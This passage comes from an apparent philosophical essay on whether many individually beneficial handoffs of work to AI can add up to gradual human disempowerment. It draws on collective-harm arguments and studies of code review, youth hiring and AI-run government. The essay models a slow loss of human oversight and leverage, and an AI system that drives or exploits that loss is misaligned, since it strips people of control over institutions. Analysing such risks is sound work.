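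The contribution reading is more promising. On this reading, the firm has added to the amount of work that institutions can get done without people, much as an emitter adds to the carbon in the atmosphere. The comparison is loose, however, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whoever emits it, whereas handing software purchases to AI removes far less human leverage than replacing a police force. Some handoffs might even increase people's influence, for example if a newspaper used AI to check government accounts that its reporters had no time to read.

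The evidence that carbon warms the planet is also much stronger than the evidence that enough handoffs would disempower humanity. If Kulveit and his co-authors are wrong about where the process leads, the firm, like the person on the quiet street, is adding to a total that will never hurt anyone.

The handoff might raise the risk of disempowerment by putting pressure on rivals to do the same and giving AI companies more money to improve their products. It might also lower the risk by failing publicly, with little damage, and persuading other firms to keep people in charge. The estimate of 1 in 100,000 for the Sunday drive is at least based on emissions data and a forecast of the harm from warming. A similar estimate for a handoff would have to start with a guess about how likely disempowerment is.

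A handoff that leaves nobody worse off is therefore not slightly damaging under either reading that requires harm. A handoff that harms a few people but benefits many others more does external harm but no net harm. Either kind can still contribute to a Type-2b disaster, if handoffs do add up to one, and either kind satisfies the risk reading if it makes that disaster even slightly more likely.

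## Whether beneficial acts can add up to a disaster

Suppose a hundred firms each hand a function to AI, and the world ends up much worse off than if none of them had. Every handoff could still have been good for the firm that made it, but at least one must have made the world as a whole worse off, once we count everyone affected and all the later effects.

The proof needs only addition. Let W(k) be everyone's lasting welfare if exactly k handoffs take place. The marginal effect of the first handoff is W(1) − W(0), the marginal effect of the second is W(2) − W(1), and so on up to the last of the N handoffs. When we add these effects together, everything between the two ends cancels out:

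[W(1) − W(0)] + [W(2) − W(1)] + ... + [W(N) − W(N−1)] = W(N) − W(0)

If the total on the right is negative, at least one of the effects on the left must be negative too. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences* (Budolfson, 2018) quotes a 1971 version of this argument by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, about people who cheat by using too much gas when the supply is under strain. Gibbard reasoned that if the combined effect of the cheats is a calamity, at least one of them must have done more harm than good.

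The harmful step may be only slightly harmful. It must be at least as bad as the average step, so if a million handoffs cause a disaster, at least one must do at least a millionth of the net damage. The others may do less, or even some good.

Someone who believes that every handoff is beneficial, and also that the handoffs together could be disastrous, therefore has four options.

- "Beneficial" may mean beneficial to whoever makes the handoff, whatever it does to other people.
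- It may leave out later effects, as when a firm judges a handoff by its first year.
- Its baseline may change from one handoff to the next, as when a firm automates only because holding out alone would be worse.
- "Better than" may not be transitive. In that case each world could be better than the one before it while the last was worse than the first, and no single number could measure welfare in all of them.

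### A hundred handoffs in three versions

If each of the hundred handoffs is worth 1 to the firm that makes it, the outcome depends on how much the handoffs harm everyone else.

| Cost to others | Change in total welfare | Handoffs that harm others | Handoffs that do net harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for every handoff | −100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.04 × k for the k-th handoff | −102 | 100 | 75 |
| 1,000 for the 61st, nothing for the rest | −900 | 1 | 1 |

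If the harm per handoff is constant, each handoff gives the firm that makes it 1 and takes 2 from other people, so the world loses 1 each time and 100 in all. This is the simplest kind of Type-2b disaster, and it fits Bostrom's phrase "slightly damaging" whether that refers to harm to others or to net harm. These handoffs are beneficial only from the firms' point of view.

The harm each handoff does to others might instead rise as handoffs accumulate. If one hospital stops scheduling operations by hand and later regrets it, it can hire someone from another hospital who still knows how. Hiring such a person gets harder as more hospitals stop. In the table's second row, the first handoff harms others by 0.04, the second by 0.08 and the hundredth by 4. The first 24 handoffs do more good than harm, the 25th breaks even, and the remaining 75 do more harm than good. Welfare peaks at 12 above its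 starting point, returns to it after the 49th handoff, and ends 102 below it.

Early evidence would be misleading here. A researcher who studied only the first handoff would find a net gain of 0.96, multiply by a hundred, and forecast a gain of 96, when the true result is a loss of 102. In *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell calls generalizing from an unrepresentative first step in a series the "First-Increment Fallacy". Chappell thinks Walter Sinnott-Armstrong commits it when he argues that a single driver's greenhouse gas emissions do no harm.

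The opposite mistake is also possible. Someone who saw that the hundredth handoff harmed others by 4 might conclude that nobody should have begun, and the world would then miss the gain of 12. Each of the first 24 handoffs harms other people a little, but a planner who cared about everyone equally would still have allowed them.

In the threshold version, no handoff harms anyone until the 61st, which does 1,000 units of harm. Perhaps a general strike could still have stopped the economy after 60 handoffs, but not after 61. Welfare rises to 60, falls to −939 at the 61st handoff, and then rises by 1 with each of the remaining 39, ending at −900. Anyone who compared the world before and after any one of those 39 handoffs would find an improvement.

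"Slightly damaging" describes the handoffs in the threshold version poorly, because ninety-nine of them do other people no harm and the remaining one does an enormous amount. Real cases may well fall in between, with several smaller thresholds or harm that rises steeply over some range.

All three versions count only the direct effect of each handoff. If one firm's handoff pushes its rivals to follow, it also causes some of the later losses, so a handoff that looks harmless in the table may do harm.

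### Nobody may have made the difference

The world would have lost the same 1,000 even if the firm that made the 61st handoff, which seems the natural one to blame, had kept its staff. The next firm in line would have made the 61st handoff instead, and the total would still have reached 99.

*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan 2011) gives an example of this kind. A butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Suppose that 67 people buy a chicken today, so he orders two crates. If any one of them had stayed at home, even the fiftieth customer, whose purchase prompted the second order, he would have sold 66 and still ordered two. If exactly 75 people had bought one, each of them could have prevented the third order by staying at home. One customer's staying at home changes the number of crates ordered only if the final total is exactly at a threshold, regardless of that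 customer's place in the line.

Once all hundred firms have gone ahead, each can truthfully say that the world would be worse off by 1 if it alone had held back, even though the collective result is a loss of 900. This doesn't contradict the sum argument, because each firm is comparing a world with a hundred handoffs to a world with 99. In the sum argument, we add up every step from zero to a hundred, including the harmful step from 60 to 61.

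Philosophers call a harm overdetermined when several people cause it together but it would have happened even if any one of them had not acted. Tomlin (2022), in *Impure non-identity problem*, gives the example of Julius Caesar's murder. The conspirators killed him together, but he would still have died if Brutus, or any other single conspirator, had not helped. If harming someone means making them worse off than they would have been if you had not acted, no individual conspirator harmed Caesar. In an example from Petersson (2018), two reviewers recommend rejecting an academic paper. If one favorable review would not have saved it, neither reviewer's decision harmed the author, although the rejection did.

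One response is to divide the loss equally, so that each of the hundred firms is responsible for 10. Kagan rejects this, arguing that a person's share of the total has no particular connection with what that person's act changed. Suppose five people together save 25 lives when four people would have been enough. Equal shares would credit each of them with five lives, and the unneeded fifth rescuer could use that credit to justify not saving someone else who then dies.

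Another response still appeals to causes but does not require a cause to make the difference alone. Nefsky argues that an act can make progress toward an outcome even if the outcome would have been the same without it. On this view, the first sixty handoffs helped bring about the loss, because the 61st could not have crossed the threshold without them. The view fits the idea of contributing to a disaster better than that of doing damage.

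The last 39 handoffs came too late to help cause the disaster, but they may make the process harder to reverse. After the 61st handoff, firms could have brought the total back below the threshold by undoing just one, but after the hundredth they would have to undo forty.

### The chance of doing great harm

Most firms won't know where the threshold is or how many others will act. Kagan thinks this uncertainty is enough to make each act wrong. Suppose a firm knows that the threshold lies somewhere from the first handoff to the hundredth, with every position equally likely, and that the other 99 firms will go ahead. Its handoff makes the difference only if the threshold is exactly 100. The chance of that is 1 in 100, and the loss would be 1,000, so the expected loss is 10, which is ten times what the firm gains.

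The expected loss is still 10 if the total comes in ten installments of 100 at different points, because the firm then has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a loss of 100. Kagan concludes that people who judge acts by their consequences can condemn contributions to collective harms in the usual way, even though nearly all of those contributions make no difference.

An expected loss of 10 happens to equal each firm's share when we divide 1,000 by a hundred, but the two figures mean different things. The share is a way of assigning blame after the disaster. The expected loss measures the risk the firm imposes on other people, given what it knows. So in a threshold disaster, every act may impose a risk even if some acts do no harm.

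The expected harm of a purchase depends on what the buyer knows, so it can also be zero. Kagan accepts this. He imagines a phone call in which someone proves to him that the butcher orders chickens in crates of 25 and that exactly 66 other people will buy one today. He would then know that his own purchase could not affect the order, so its expected harm to chickens would be zero.

Kagan treats such cases as rare, but Budolfson thinks they are common. In his main example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. Kagan's reasoning seems to imply that each customer has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 extra shirts, or one extra shirt on average. But a customer who has seen Richard's sales figures knows that an 18,001st sale is extremely unlikely, so the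 expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero.

Budolfson argues that real supply chains contain plenty of slack of this kind, such as unsold meat that ends up as dog food. The probability of making a difference depends mainly on how far away the nearest threshold is. People often know something about that distance, so they can't just assume that every position is equally likely.

Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies that slack moves thresholds but does not remove them. A customer who knows that some slack exists still knows little about where the new thresholds are. Hedden adds that small effects can last. Slightly lower profits this year may not change how many cattle a rancher raises, but they may affect whether he stays in business or whether someone else enters it. Hedden concedes that people who learn more about the thresholds and about one another's behavior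 will usually find that the expected effect of their own act has shrunk, unless they are among the few who learn that the total is right at a threshold.

An early firm resembles Richard's customers in some respects, but handoffs accumulate, while the count of Richard's sales restarts every month. Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is 61 and five firms have made handoffs. If the count of handoffs also restarted every month, the sixth firm would be right to feel safe because the total is far below 61. But since they accumulate, its handoff would be as necessary as the last if the final total were exactly 61. The firm therefore needs to know how many handoffs there will eventually be, as well as how many there have been so far.

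A firm may have reasonable grounds for forecasting how many handoffs will occur. If it gains 1 from a handoff that might trigger a loss of 1,000, the expected loss exceeds the gain only if the chance of making the difference is above 1 in 1,000. Suppose the sixth firm is almost sure that handoffs will either stall before the fortieth or continue to the hundredth, and sees only a 1 in 2,000 chance that they will stop at exactly 61, where its own handoff would make the difference. Its expected loss is then 0.5, half of its gain, so by this calculation it should go ahead, even though it thinks a disaster is quite possible.

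Climate change raises the same difficulty, since a single car trip makes us reach any threshold only an instant sooner. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, notes that a trip could make a lasting difference if global emissions peaked just as they reached a threshold and then declined. This is very unlikely, so the expected harm of a trip may be smaller than the pleasure it gives. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, holds that some acts have no chance of making a difference.

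Suppose all hundred firms have good evidence that the other 99 will go ahead and that the threshold is 61. Each firm correctly concludes that its own handoff will do no harm, but the world loses 900. In *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), Chappell says that if everyone else is certain to cause a harm, it is sensible to excuse one person and blame the others. But he recognizes that the real worry is a case in which everyone follows the correct moral theory and the group still does harm. The hundred firms seem to be in that position if, under the correct theory, each should consider only what its own act would change.

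Expected harm is therefore most useful when firms know very little. So little is known about gradual disempowerment that a firm today probably can't rule out making a difference. But it also can't show that its chance of doing so is anywhere near 1 in N, and it may have good reason to think that other firms will keep delegating no matter what it does.

### Harms too small to feel

Some collective harms seem to have no threshold, such as one the philosopher Derek Parfit described in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* gives a version in which a victim is wired to a machine with a dial, and each of a thousand torturers turns the dial up by one notch. Each notch adds so little current that the victim can't feel the difference, but after a thousand notches he is in agony. Every torturer can say that the victim would have been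 in just as much pain without his own turn.

If that is right, a thousand acts that each change nothing add up to something terrible. The sum argument must then be wrong, because it implies that the total effect of those acts is zero.

Parfit thought that harms could be real even when nobody notices them, in which case each torturer does a little harm. But he also proposed that even an act that harms no one may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Vance (2025) quotes Parfit's remark that this appeal to the group is "less controversial". In later unpublished work on "Harmless Polluters", Parfit suggested that a polluter should remember that they are "a member of a group who together do great harm".

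Nefsky asks who belongs to the group that causes the pain. If one torturer's turn of the dial makes no difference to the pain, he can say that he isn't among those who cause it. Parfit's principle may be true, but it needs to define membership in a way that explains why taking part is wrong.

Kagan instead denies that the case is possible. Suppose we ask the victim at each setting of the dial whether he is in pain, and he says no at 0 and yes at 1,000. If every setting felt exactly like the one before it, he would give the same answer at each setting as at the one before, and would still say no at 1,000. So his answer must change at some setting, and there he must feel different from how he would have felt one notch lower.

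The change may be as slight as the victim reporting mild discomfort 11 times in 100 instead of 10. He may be unable to tell two neighboring settings apart when he compares them directly, yet still notice that one feels like zero and the other doesn't. Kagan concludes that the torturers' case has thresholds like the butcher's, except that there are many of them and each involves a small amount of pain.

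Nefsky replied in the same year with *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm*. She argues that there may be no exact point at which things get worse. Kagan assumes that when a village overfishes its lake, the removal of some particular fish makes the population collapse. But there may be no sharp line between a population that can replenish itself and one that can't, just as no exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest.

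She adds the example of a meter that displays only whole kilovolts. Someone raises the voltage in tiny steps, and the display changes as the voltage nears one kilovolt. The precise moment probably depends on a fluctuation in the machine or the room, so we can't say that the display would have stayed the same without the last step.

Chappell answers both examples in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013). In his view, the word "healthy" is vague, but the lake contains a definite number of fish, which will have a definite number of young, and each fish removed (or every few fish) makes the lake's prospects slightly worse. If we hold the meter's fluctuation fixed, there must be some minimum voltage at which the display would have changed at that moment, so if the last step was not the crucial one, some earlier step was.

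Chappell's answers seem right for fish and meters, which come in definite quantities, but pain is harder because it is less clear that every level of pain has a definite place on a scale. In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) partly agrees with Kagan, since the leading theories of vagueness all imply that a threshold exists in every case of collective harm. But the threshold may be imperceptible, so if only perceptible differences matter morally, crossing it need not count as a harm.

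Nefsky has another variant, with a single victim, in which each of the thousand torturers gets a pleasant back massage for taking part. Each massage seems to be worth more than one notch of pain is bad. Chappell replies in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) that if this is true of every notch, the thousand massages must together be worth more than the victim's whole ordeal. If they aren't, at least one notch did more harm than its massage did good. This is the sum argument again. (Many people would think the torture wrong even if the massages were worth more, because one person bears all the pain, but that is an objection to adding up welfare across people.)

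The dispute matters less for AI than for torture, because a person who can no longer find work, or whose government no longer needs their taxes, has lost something whether or not they felt each step. Small changes in bargaining power might be real even if no one can notice them.

### A man who turns his own dial

The philosopher Warren Quinn made the puzzle harder in 1990 by giving the gains and the pain to the same person. In his example, a man wears a device that sends an electric current through his body. The device has settings from 0 to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between adjacent settings. Once a week he may move up one setting in exchange for $10,000, but he can never move back down.

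Each week, moving up seems sensible, since he will be $10,000 richer and feel no worse. But after a thousand weeks he has $10 million and is in such agony that he would gladly give it all back to return to zero.

Most ways of explaining away a beneficial step fail here, because the steps harm nobody else and the man can take later effects into account by considering the rest of his life at each setting. If he is right to prefer every setting to the one below it, and also right to prefer zero to 1,000, then "better than" is not transitive, and no number W(k) can represent how well off he is.

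Quinn thought that the man's preferences could be reasonable even though they were circular. He advised choosing a sensible stopping point in advance and sticking to it, even when one more step looked attractive.

Kagan's argument suggests instead that some of the moves must make the pain slightly worse, even if the man can't detect this by comparing two neighboring settings. Avoiding a slight worsening that lasts for the rest of his life could easily be worth more than $10,000 to him, especially once he is rich. On this view, he makes a mistake at some steps because he treats a difference he can't detect as no difference.

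Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, argues that the relation "is experienced as equally harmful" need not be transitive. In a long row of color patches, each patch can look the same as the next, although the first looks quite different from the last. Pain may work the same way.

But being unable to tell two things apart doesn't make them equally good. If color patch A looks the same as B, and B looks the same as C, but A and C look different, then B must differ from at least one of the others. The example shows that our comparisons are imprecise, but not that a series of real improvements can end in disaster. Quinn's case remains difficult for anyone who thinks pain is bad only to the extent that the sufferer can notice it. For other kinds of welfare, giving up transitivity seems a large sacrifice.

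Hedden identifies a less drastic exception. Two outcomes may be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equal. Suppose a city uses AI to decide benefit claims the day they are filed, and residents lose a little of their say over how officials treat them. Someone might think the new arrangement is neither better nor worse than the old one. If the two arrangements were exactly equal, deciding claims a minute faster should make the new one better, but it might not.

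If two outcomes can be on a par, meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good, a series of handoffs can end in disaster even though no handoff made things worse. But if every handoff made things better, the series cannot leave the world worse than it started, as long as "better than" is transitive.

Another exception involves infinitely many people. In Hedden's example, each person has a switch, and everyone goes to hell if infinitely many of them flip it. One more flip can't turn a finite number of flips into an infinite one, so no individual makes a difference. The number of firms is finite, so this exception doesn't apply to AI.

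### A lost railway

The economist Alfred Kahn gave a real example in a 1966 essay, *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*. Ithaca, New York, where he lived, had lost its passenger railway service. Travelers chose how to travel one trip at a time, and in good weather they often preferred to drive, fly or take a bus. Ticket sales no longer covered the cost of the trains, so the service ended. But the railway had been the only way in and out of town that was reliable in all weather, and Kahn would have paid something to keep it available.

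Nobody had asked the residents whether they wanted a railway at all. Suppose that 5,000 of them would each have paid $40 a year to keep the trains as a fallback, and that the line was losing $150,000 a year. Together they would have paid $200,000, so closing the line made the town worse off. But the railway could charge only people who traveled, so residents who drove in good weather paid nothing on those days for having the trains as a fallback.

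Each drive benefited the driver, but it also cost the railway a fare and brought the closure slightly nearer. The drivers had little reason to consider either effect, and perhaps no single trip determined whether the trains kept running. So in Kahn's case, each act benefits the actor but has a later effect that the actor doesn't consider, and no one needs to have circular preferences.

Employees who can still do a job without AI are like the railway in that they are valuable mostly on the rare day when the usual method fails. A firm that judges each task separately will rarely find a reason to keep paying them. Kahn's example can't show that losses of this kind ever become catastrophic, because Ithaca's residents still had roads after they lost their train service.

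### Evolutionary dead ends

Bostrom looks for more extreme examples among other species. He suggests in a note that some species may have destroyed themselves with an invention, if we think of evolutionary adaptations as inventions. He mentions species that adapt to a narrow niche and permanently lose the traits they would need elsewhere, social spiders that begin living in inbred colonies, and flowering plants that switch from exchanging pollen to fertilizing themselves.

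Self-fertilizing plants show how an advantage can end in extinction. A plant that fertilizes itself can produce seeds even when no pollinator or partner is nearby, so it may leave more offspring than its neighbors. Over many generations, self-fertilizing plants may take over the whole population. But their descendants tend to be less genetically varied, which can make it harder for them to adapt to a new disease or a changing climate.

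Self-fertilization was advantageous at every stage in the usual biological sense, because the plants that had it left more offspring than the plants that didn't. That compares a plant with its rivals at a particular time, not a self-fertilizing population with the one that would otherwise have existed a thousand generations later. Natural selection could therefore favor every step toward extinction even if no step was good for the species.

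## Who gains from handing a function to AI, and compared with what

The claim that handing a function to AI benefits whoever does it may be true only in a limited sense, just as a plant that fertilizes itself can outcompete its neighbors while helping to drive its species extinct. Whether the claim holds depends on who counts as handing over the function, what would have happened otherwise, and the period over which the gains are measured.

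A company may benefit from handing a function to AI while some of the people in it end up worse off. Suppose the head of claims at an insurance company replaces half of her staff with an AI system and earns a bonus for cutting costs. The owners gain too if the system works. If it approves too many bad claims, they lose money, perhaps after she has moved to another job. The remaining staff spend their days on the cases the system gets wrong.

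Economists say there is a principal-agent problem when someone acts on behalf of people whose interests differ from her own. Bostrom describes one in a note about risky physics experiments. The officials who decide which research to fund may care more about intellectual curiosity than taxpayers do, and less about safety or practical benefits. They could then fund a particle accelerator when the public would rather spend the money on something else.

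Whether a handoff is slightly damaging, in the sense of harming others, also depends on whom we count as making the decision. If the head of claims made it, the extra trouble for her staff is a loss to other people, but if the company made it, the trouble is a loss to the company itself.

### When each firm's best choice leaves both worse off

Imagine two rival accounting firms that each make $10 million a year in profit. Either firm can hand its routine work to AI. This costs $2 million a year more than it saves in wages, but clients get their accounts back sooner. If only one firm switches, it attracts clients from its rival who are worth $4 million a year in profit. If both switch, no clients move. The table gives one firm's yearly profit in millions of dollars.

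| | Rival keeps its staff | Rival uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its staff | 10 | 6 |
| Firm uses AI | 12 | 8 |

If the rival keeps its staff, the firm makes 12 by switching and 10 by staying. If the rival switches, the firm makes 8 by switching and 6 by staying. Switching is better in both cases, and the rival can reason the same way, so both firms switch and make 8 instead of 10. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

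Each firm is $2 million better off than if it had refused to hand over the function while its rival went ahead, but $2 million worse off than if neither had switched. Both comparisons are correct, but a manager who has to decide this year can act only on the first. Two firms might keep an informal agreement not to switch, since each could punish the other for breaking it, but a million firms could not.

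These handoffs still fit the harm-per-act assumption, because each one does external harm. It gives the firm that makes it $2 million and costs the rival $4 million, so the two firms together lose $2 million.

But the example leaves out the clients. If quicker accounts are worth $3 million to the clients of each firm that switches, each handoff costs the two firms $2 million and gives the clients $3 million. The public gains from the race even though the firms regret it, as often happens when businesses compete. An argument that competition makes handoffs dangerous therefore has to show that people outside the industry lose more from them than they gain as customers.

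### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double output within a year. Output was measured by the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company accepts.

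The researchers compared each developer's output before and after that person started using AI. To allow for company-wide trends, they also compared them with colleagues whose use of AI did not change in the same months. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, but AI probably explains only part of that increase. Their main estimate is that using AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46. They are more confident that AI raised output than about how much, because developers chose when to start using it.

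The gain also took time to develop. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer first used AI and doubled only after about nine months. A manager who judged the tools after a few weeks would have missed most of the benefit, so people can overlook gains as well as losses when they evaluate over a short period.

The technology officer could report that the company had met the target. The company's owners probably gained too, since spending on the main AI tool reached only $856 per developer in April 2026, a small sum next to a programmer's monthly salary. But the study does not measure what the added code was worth. Developers were active on about one more day a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 per cent.

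Much of the extra work fell on the people who review code before the company accepts it. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company coped mainly by having software do more of the checking. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 per cent before the rollout to 68 per cent by the end, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent.

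Handing the writing of code to AI thus gave the company a reason to hand over the review of code as well. Automated review may well have been better than asking tired reviewers to read a flood of AI-written changes. But in early 2024 people wrote the company's code and other people read it, and the two handoffs together removed much of that human oversight. Someone who judged each handoff only against the situation just before it would never compare the result with early 2024.

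The reviewers' extra work is an external harm if the maker is the developer who uses AI, but an internal one if the maker is the company. The evidence of harm to customers is weaker. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But many defects never lead to a reversal, and the reversal rate is a poor guide to whether people will understand the code in five years.

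He and colleagues regard the company as close to an ideal case because it did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects, so other firms may gain less.

### More code, but few more users

More output for the developer does not always mean more for the public. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many people who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately.

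Developers who had adopted every kind of AI tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases. In four large app marketplaces, developers released more new apps, but total use of apps in their first three months after launch did not rise. A growing share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience.

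The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover good ones, and the data don't show which. The data also leave out most of the software that companies build for their own use, which might benefit employees a good deal.

Demirer and colleagues think that the gains shrink because people still have to do the later stages, such as reviewing changes and launching the product. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and zero would mean not at all. A simple version shows how strong this limit is. Let C be the amount of code and H the human effort, both starting at 1 and equally important:

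output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If H stays the same, doubling C raises output by about 21 per cent, and increasing C without limit raises it by only 26 per cent.

As long as this holds, a firm with excellent coding tools still needs people who can decide what is fit to release, and those people keep some bargaining power. But their scarcity makes their work the most valuable to automate next, and the company that He and colleagues studied had already begun automating it.

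Some programmers who use AI also burden people who have no part in the decision. According to Scientific American, open-source projects have reported more low-quality submissions produced with AI, which take up their core developers' time. A maintainer may spend part of an evening rejecting a contribution that someone used AI to write in order to save an hour. This external harm resembles Type-2b in that many people each do a little of it for convenience, though a backlog of bad submissions is far less serious than the devastation of civilization.

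Customers might gain from AI through lower prices, but French firms do not expect to cut prices much. Genre and Parpais (2026) analyzed a Banque de France survey from early 2026, in which 31 per cent of the firms using generative AI said they had already seen productivity gains. Many firms, then, had adopted it without seeing a clear gain, maybe because they expected one later or because their competitors were adopting it. Firms in the survey expected larger gains over the next three years, a moderately negative effect on employment and no significant fall in their selling prices. If the firms are right, most of the benefit will go to owners, the remaining staff or the companies that sell AI, unless customers get a better product for the same money.

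### The people a firm does not hire

A firm can replace entry-level workers without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer of them. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for signs of this in American payroll records through June 2026, which covered 3.5 to 5 million employees a month.

Researchers ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, while in the other three fifths it grew by about 10 per cent. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations. Most of the gap came from reduced hiring, and it appeared mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright rather than to help with them. Experienced workers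 had no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses.

If AI caused the gap, this is a fairly clear case of external harm. A graduate whom a firm would have hired in 2021 but doesn't hire now is not in the firm's accounts, and probably never learns which firm it was. Unlike a threshold harm, this loss could grow with each handoff, since every firm that cuts its intake removes a few openings. The payroll records don't show whether the employers who hired fewer young people made more money, so they can't be used to measure any private gain.

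Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, so they don't establish that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for how much education an occupation requires, it is larger in their sample than in national surveys, and some of the divergence between occupations began before ChatGPT. The Economic Innovation Group (2026), an American think tank, called the AI explanation flawed when the estimate stood at 16 per cent. Higher interest rates may instead have reduced hiring in the same occupations. But the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers leave out technology firms. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain.

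Evidence from other countries is mixed. Mehdi and Frenette's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment in Canada generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not AI could do much of the work. They could not tell whether the recent trends reflected AI or other causes, such as trade tensions and rapid changes in population. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports the conclusion of a Statistics Canada study in its title. The Bank of Canada also sees no broad change in the labor market, but thinks people may be finding it harder than in 2019 to get jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI.

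The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) similarly concludes that existing studies cannot determine the total effect on jobs. It also finds an apparent slowdown in young people's employment, and adds that some companies blame AI for layoffs they are making for other reasons. Those layoffs do harm workers, but handing work to AI did not cause them.

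In a survey of euro-area businesses, the Banque de France (2026) found that manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster growth in their own staff. This may be compatible with job losses across the economy. In the example of the two accounting firms, the one that switches alone could easily expand and hire because it has taken clients from its rival. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't measures what a firm gains compared with being the only one to refuse. It does not show what happens to employment when everyone adopts AI.

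### Asking AI what to do

The same person can also gain from a handoff at one time and lose from it at another. In *Who's in Charge?*, four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values.

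Severe risks were rare. The most common, a risk of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate and severe risks of any kind were concentrated in personal matters, appearing in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software.

A transcript seldom shows what happened afterwards, so these figures measure the potential for harm. Signs of actual harm were even rarer. Users seemed to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying, in the researchers' paraphrase, "It wasn't me". The true rates may be higher, because people who regret following advice often don't come back to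 report it.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk above average, and did the same where they appeared to have accepted something false. Ratings were well below average only where conversations showed signs, often including regret, of distorted actions or value judgments.

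That pattern makes immediate satisfaction poor evidence of benefit, since people's ratings can't reflect harm they haven't noticed. But it doesn't prove that they were worse off, because the users who leave ratings may be unusual, each rating covers a whole conversation, and some people may sincerely want to let someone else decide. People can also lose a skill without losing control, as in the paper's example of someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars.

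Most of the loss here falls on the user, so personal use is a weak example of external harm. Other people are sometimes harmed, such as a relative who receives a cruel message or a colleague whom the user wrongly accuses of spying. The study also concerns whether people believe and act as they would want to, not whether they have any influence over institutions. A country could hand its economy and government to AI even if nobody there had conversations of this kind.

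### Governments as makers of handoffs

When a government delegates a function to AI, the person who decides to do so can be far removed from the people affected. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement. Diella had previously helped citizens obtain official documents online. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and make them free of corruption.

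If it did, taxpayers would pay less for roads, honest companies would win more contracts, and corrupt officials would lose their bribes. But honest officials would lose the chance to object to a bad contract, and whoever controlled the system would have fewer people to persuade. The presidential decree made Prime Minister Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so the title of minister did not make the system independent of him.

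Rama's claim about corruption was a promise rather than a measured result. Testing it would require comparing prices and the numbers of bidders and successful legal challenges before and after the change. Even good results would not show who had gained power, which depends on who can change the system's instructions and whether anyone outside the government can inspect them.

The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that it would use AI to help write new laws and suggest amendments to old ones. The government expected this to make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster, but that forecast did not cover the quality of the laws. Speed is useful to the officials who draft legislation, but residents gain only if they want the resulting laws, and they do not elect the government that makes them.

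Democracies may have less to fear at first. Duvenaud told Wiblin that politicians who take advice from AI will probably be more effective, and that voters will feel better represented in the short run. He expects politicians gradually to do little more than pass on what the AI recommends. He also predicts that parties will promise to keep humans in charge but fail to, because competition will leave governments little choice. No experiment or survey supports these predictions. The situation he describes resembles the two-firm example, since a government that kept slow human procedures might lose out to rivals and still wish that no government had delegated.

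In Bostrom's note on AI police and robot workers, a ruler gains because citizens can no longer prevent a mass killing by rebelling or bringing the economy down. It would be absurd to say only that "the government" benefits. The ruler's benefit is the citizens' loss of leverage, whereas any loss of human leverage is a side effect when a hospital buys scheduling software.

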